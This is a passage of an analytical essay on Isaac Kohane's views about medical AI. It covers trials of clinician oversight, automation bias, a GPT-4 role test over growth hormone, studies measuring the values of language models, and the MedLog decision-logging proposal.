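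The study that comes closest to what Labenz asked for took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. In 2025, Robert Korom and colleagues from Penda and OpenAI reported on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. They randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o that ran inside the record system. It checked what the clinician entered and showed green if it found no problem, yellow for advice worth considering and red for a possible danger. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report feeling better afterwards, so the study does not establish that the tool improved patients' health. OpenAI also had an interest in the result.

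Still, the trial answers much of Kohane's objection. It covered general primary care, and both groups worked for the same clinics, so differences between health systems couldn't explain the result. The model's role was also very close to that of the partner he described. The important difference from "trust but verify" is that at Penda the clinician went first and the model checked the clinician's work.

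### Whether doctors notice the errors

When the model goes first, the danger is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when they could see that it is wrong. Qazi's group tested this in a second trial in 2025. They gave 44 doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which the doctors were free to ignore. All the doctors had the same 20 hours of training, which covered how to evaluate such advice critically. Half of them received sound advice, and the other half received advice with errors planted in three of the six cases. Scores averaged 85 percent with the sound advice and 73 percent with the flawed advice.

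Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by an AI. In a 2023 study in Radiology, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80 percent right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20 percent right and the most experienced 46 percent. This is a problem if weaker doctors are expected to check a model that is supposed to make up for their weaknesses.

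In real use, errors will be much rarer than in these experiments, which probably makes them harder to catch. Wachter (2023), in *Will GPT-4 be the technology that finally transforms healthcare for the better?*, asks how doctors can stay alert when the AI is right 98 percent of the time. At that rate, a doctor who reads 20 answers a day would see an error about every two and a half days, and would more likely than not read 30 answers in a row without seeing one.

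Kohane has made a similar observation about tools that draft medical notes. Trials had found that the tools saved no time, and he told Microsoft Research that the doctors were probably being unusually meticulous because they knew someone was monitoring them (the Hawthorne effect). Once the attention is gone, he said, doctors use a technology "with much less inspection, for the better and for the worse". If he is right, trials overstate how well doctors will check in ordinary practice, and the safeguard he insisted on in 2023 weakens as doctors get used to the tool.

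Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, worries even more about lost skill. He points to deadly crashes in which normally reliable automation failed and inexperienced pilots could not fly the plane without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found some evidence of lost skill in medicine at four Polish centers that had introduced an AI to spot growths during colonoscopy. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not randomized, so another change in those months may explain the drop. At Penda, by contrast, the share of visits in which a clinician's entries first triggered a red alert fell from about 45 to 35 percent over the course of the study, which suggests that clinicians were learning from the warnings. The results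 may differ because AI Consult let clinicians commit to an answer before it corrected them, while the colonoscopy tool pointed out growths before doctors had found them.

A doctor reading one answer at a time also can't see an error that only shows up across many patients. Kohane's example is a model that sets a drug's dose 20 percent too high, so that complications rise from 1 percent of patients to 5 percent. A doctor with 25 patients on the drug would see about one complication and not find it unusual. His remedy is MedLog, a record of each decision that includes the exact version of the model and the data it had. It would let a hospital find the pattern without relying on any one doctor to notice it.

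Many patients have no doctor to check the output. According to the patient advocate e-Patient Dave (2023), Kohane told a meeting about AI ethics that the real problem was the half of humanity who can't see a doctor at all. He asked the audience to picture a nurse with modest training in a remote village, typing a patient's symptoms into ChatGPT. A strict rule that a doctor must check the output would deny that patient ChatGPT's help.

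The evidence suggests the nurse makes a large difference. Most of the clinicians at Penda were clinical officers, who have less training than doctors, and the tool helped them. People with no training do much worse. Andrew Bean and colleagues published a randomized study of 1,298 members of the British public in Nature Medicine in 2026, using written scenarios and models from 2024. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, which was no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home. They often left out important symptoms or didn't pick the right answer from those the model offered.

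## His later concern: whose interests the advice serves

Kohane came to worry less about fabrication and other errors a doctor can check, such as a wrong dose or blood count, than about advice that passes those checks but serves someone other than the patient. In 2025 he told Microsoft Research that the more fundamental question was what values the models express. He recalled a cocktail party during his training at which his own dentist wondered aloud whether that spring's procedures would bring in enough money to fix up his yacht. A few weeks earlier, the dentist had proposed an expensive procedure to Kohane. The procedure may have been sound, but Kohane no longer knew why the dentist had recommended it.

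### The growth hormone test

His main example, from his own specialty, is a 14-year-old boy whose height has always been at the 10th percentile, meaning that about one boy in ten his age is shorter. The case appears in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024), a New England Journal of Medicine article that Kohane co-wrote. In a test that prompts the body to release growth hormone, the boy's level peaks at 8 nanograms per milliliter. The normal range starts at 10 in the United States and at 7 in many other countries. His bone age is 15, slightly ahead of his actual age, and his doctors have found no mutation or other cause.

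The team gave this case to GPT-4 in separate sessions. In the role of a pediatric endocrinologist, it wrote to the boy's insurer and strongly recommended starting growth hormone as soon as possible. In the role of the insurer's representative, it wrote back to the doctor and refused. Kohane told Microsoft Research that he tended to agree with the insurer on medical grounds, because the hormone adds only a couple of inches, over many years, to the height of children who aren't deficient.

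Both letters rest on the same facts. A peak of 8 is low by the American cut-off and normal by the other. GPT-4 cited the boy's bone age in both letters, arguing as the doctor that little time was left to treat him and as the insurer that he was growing as expected. The doctor's letter exaggerates when it calls the 10th percentile a "significant and persistent deviation" from expected growth. A fact-checker could object to that phrase, but GPT-4 could drop it and still ask for the treatment.

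What remains is a disagreement about how much the outcome is worth. Yu and colleagues recommend going back to medical decision analysis, a method from the 1950s that keeps the chance of an outcome separate from its value to the people involved. Put very simply, the treatment is worth giving if

p × G > B

Here p is the chance that the boy ends up noticeably taller, G is what the extra height is worth, and B is the burden of the treatment, including its price, two years of daily injections and rare side effects. Researchers can estimate p. But G may be large for a boy who would take the injections to gain 2 centimeters, while for an insurer G may be close to zero and B is mostly the price, so the two can agree on p and still disagree about whether he should be treated.

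The published test is weaker than Kohane's retelling of it. He recalled asking GPT-4 in each role whether the boy should get the hormone, and described a "180-degree change in decision-making". In the article, though, GPT-4 had to write a letter seeking approval when it played the endocrinologist, so it could hardly have argued against treatment. As the insurer, it could decide either way. The printed letters mostly show that GPT-4 will argue competently for whoever it is told to represent. This becomes a problem when the reader can't see the instruction. Kohane expects such roles to move into system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model and that users normally don't see.

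### An AI for each side

Growth hormone for one patient costs tens of thousands of dollars a year. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025) quotes Kohane's estimate that a 3 percent fall in insurers' authorization rates across the health care system could redirect billions of dollars.

Kohane had expected such a contest from the start. In April 2023 he told The Cognitive Revolution that insurers, hospitals and patients would each have an AI aligned with them, at least in the medium term. He hoped the patient's AI would win and thought it would have the most public support. At Countway Library that spring, he said doctors were already pasting old letters into GPT to produce requests for insurers' approval. Shaywitz, the moderator, imagined the insurer's software automatically denying them.

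Kohane is just as suspicious of hospitals. On the 2025 podcast, Lee described having a growth on his cheek frozen off. The human scribe wrote that the growth had kept him from wearing a COVID mask safely, which nobody had mentioned during the visit, and that detail supported a billing code with full reimbursement. Lee suspected an AI scribe would not have done this. Kohane agreed, but said this was only true "today". He said most hospitals are losing money and upcoding, or exaggerating a visit to get a better-paid code, is standard practice, so hospitals will align any AI that gets in the way with their own interests. He had the same worry about a model that correctly advises against an MRI scan, because the scans make hospitals a lot of money.

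This is a prediction based on incentives, and Kohane gave no example of a hospital that had done it. But a hospital could instruct its note-writing tool to include every true detail that supports a higher-paying billing code, and a doctor comparing the note with the conversation would find nothing to correct.

### Measuring a model's values

One boy's case can't show which way a model usually leans. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to measure this with triage, the choice of whom to see first. He had GPT-4o invent 1,800 short patient descriptions, drew 200 random pairs and decided which patient in each pair a doctor should see first. Then he asked GPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose, three times each. He scored their agreement with him using Cohen's kappa:

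κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than guessing would produce. Gemini scored 0.23, and GPT-4o and Claude each scored 0.17. If the two answers are equally common, a kappa of 0.17 means agreeing on 58 or 59 pairs in 100, compared with 50 by guessing. On the pairs he considered hard, no model scored above 0.11. He then showed the models 100 of his decisions on other pairs as a guide. GPT-4o's agreement rose to 0.26, but Gemini's fell to 0.14 and Claude's to 0.05.

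It is hard to infer the models' values from these numbers because their answers were barely consistent across runs. GPT-4o's three runs matched each other slightly less often than chance would predict, and Claude's slightly more often. Claude was perfectly consistent only on an easier set of 20 pairs, though Harvard Magazine describes it as strongly consistent in this experiment. The experiment also used a single doctor's preferences as the standard. Kohane (2025), in *The Human Values Project*, calls for an international study that would collect such decisions from professionals and lay people with very different perspectives.

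Kohane co-authored a later and much more informative study, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 50 dilemmas in which both options are medically reasonable, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will. They put each dilemma ten times to each of 12 models and once to each of 25 American doctors.

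They scored every option on four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public good). An option gets +1 for a value it promotes, −1 for one it violates and 0 otherwise. For each value, Δ is the first option's score minus the second's. If p is the share of times that someone picks the first option, the model is

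log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄

The fitted weights w show which values the choices favor. A doctor who keeps choosing what the patient wants, even at some risk, gets a large weight for autonomy. The team then converted the weights into shares that add up to 100 percent.

The doctors often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70 percent of them chose the same option. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82 percent of cases, and was no less consistent where the doctors were split. Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the range of individual doctors. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) gave autonomy a share of 6 to 13 percent, compared with 44 percent for the doctors as a group. OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.2, partly funded the study.

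The exact shares are less reliable than they look. When other physicians scored the options again, the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 models. The order of the models by distance from the doctors changed much less, so the finding that GPT-5.2 was unusual is better supported than any figure for its autonomy share. The profiles also apply only to the versions tested, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2.

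The explanations are the most troubling result for a doctor checking the output, because the models usually discussed the values on both sides and then made the same choice as before. A single answer can therefore look balanced even when the model consistently leans one way. A hospital that relies on one model applies the same priorities to all its patients, whereas a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can find another doctor.

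The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes a paper Kohane led in NEJM AI that proposes addressing this with labels showing each tool's priorities, since some tools may favor saving costs and others patient autonomy or aggressive treatment. A label would help a hospital choose between tools. It would be much less useful as a check on the hospital itself, which could add a billing instruction the next day. Someone would therefore have to repeat the tests whenever the model or its instructions changed.

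### Compared with what?

Kohane does not want to delay using AI in medicine until these questions are settled. In *Compared with What?*, an October 2024 article, he argued for judging AI against the care patients now get. Medicine has incredible cures, he told Microsoft Research, but not much primary care. Even residents at Massachusetts General Hospital couldn't find a primary care doctor. People facing a six-month wait for an appointment will show a model a picture of their rash in the meantime.

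He makes the same comparison for bias. Doctors have biases too, but there are more than 100,000 doctors, and he has no way to measure their biases and practically no way to change them. He can easily measure a model's biases and correct at least some of them.

The obvious objection to comparing AI with present care is that poor care sets a low bar. A model can be better than a six-month wait and still be much worse than a decent clinic, and a health system could use the comparison as an excuse not to hire doctors. Kohane's one condition is that the AI must not cause a catastrophe, by which he means a systematic error that nobody notices. That answers only part of the objection. His comparison suits a patient who must choose tonight between a model and nothing, but a health system planning its budget has other options. A model could also be more accurate than present care even if its advice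 favored the insurer in every close call.

### MedLog

His safeguard against unnoticed errors is MedLog, which he modeled on syslog, the running record that computer systems keep of their own activity. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025), on which Kohane is a senior author, describes the design. Each use of a model creates a record with nine fields: a header with the time and an identifier, the model and its version, the user, the patient, the inputs, any intermediate steps, the output, the outcome and the user's feedback. The software opens the record when the model starts, so even a failed run is recorded, and it can add the outcome later.

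In Kohane's example of the dose set 20 percent too high, a hospital with 200 patients on the drug would see about ten complications when it expected two. Ten or more would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. An analyst could sort the records by model version to see whether the rise began with an update. Comparing the logged doses with the recommended ones would be faster and could expose the error before it hurt anyone.

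A log prevents harm only if someone reads it. Kohane compares MedLog to an aircraft's black box, which investigators open after a crash, but he also wants hospitals to notice when a practice is "turning a little weird" before a patient dies. A pilot project in Bern suggests that this can work. The intensive care unit there logged an AI that warns of failing circulation or breathing, and found that 16.5 percent of its alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already paying close attention. The team stopped sending those alarms to doctors. The log also showed a more dangerous fault. The longer a patient had gone without a laboratory test, the lower the risk the AI predicted, even for patients who got worse within eight hours. Bedside staff could hardly have noticed this, because the AI also gives no alarm when a patient is stable.

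MedLog is still a proposal, with four pilots in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States. The largest covered 791,319 patients, but its AI only predicted whether they would turn up for appointments. No pilot involved a chatbot advising on treatment. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that medicine has no broadly adopted standard for recording each use of AI. They also propose logging only a sample of the detailed data in some settings, which saves storage but could make rare errors harder to trace.

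MedLog might also help with Kohane's worry about values, because the inputs it records are supposed to include the instructions given to the model. A full record of the growth hormone refusal would include the instruction to represent the insurer. But the insurer would probably hold that record, and a logging format can't force the insurer to show it to the boy's parents, so MedLog seems more useful against accidents than against deliberate steering.

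### Catastrophic risk

Kohane told The Cognitive Revolution that these were "medical alignment issues, not end of civilization alignment issues". At Countway Library in 2023, he was asked about the view that AI could end the world. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had begun warning about AI, had just left Google. Kohane answered by talking about medicine as it was then. He was convinced that doctors could use GPT-4 safely with the right controls, and he didn't see a catastrophe there. But he expected a big pushback from people the American system pays per procedure, because a program that recommends fewer procedures threatens their income. He thought they would present their objections as concerns about catastrophe.

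His answer was reasonable for GPT-4, but it barely addresses Hinton's worry about more capable systems. Lee, on the same panel, was certain that GPT-4 would not cause human extinction but thought it would be foolish not to take the longer-term path seriously. Kohane may well be right that some opponents have financial motives, but that wouldn't make the warnings false, and Hinton had no income from surgery to protect. Kohane's forecast had also changed by 2025. He had expected hospitals to resist AI because it threatened their income, but now expected them to adopt it and tune it for billing.
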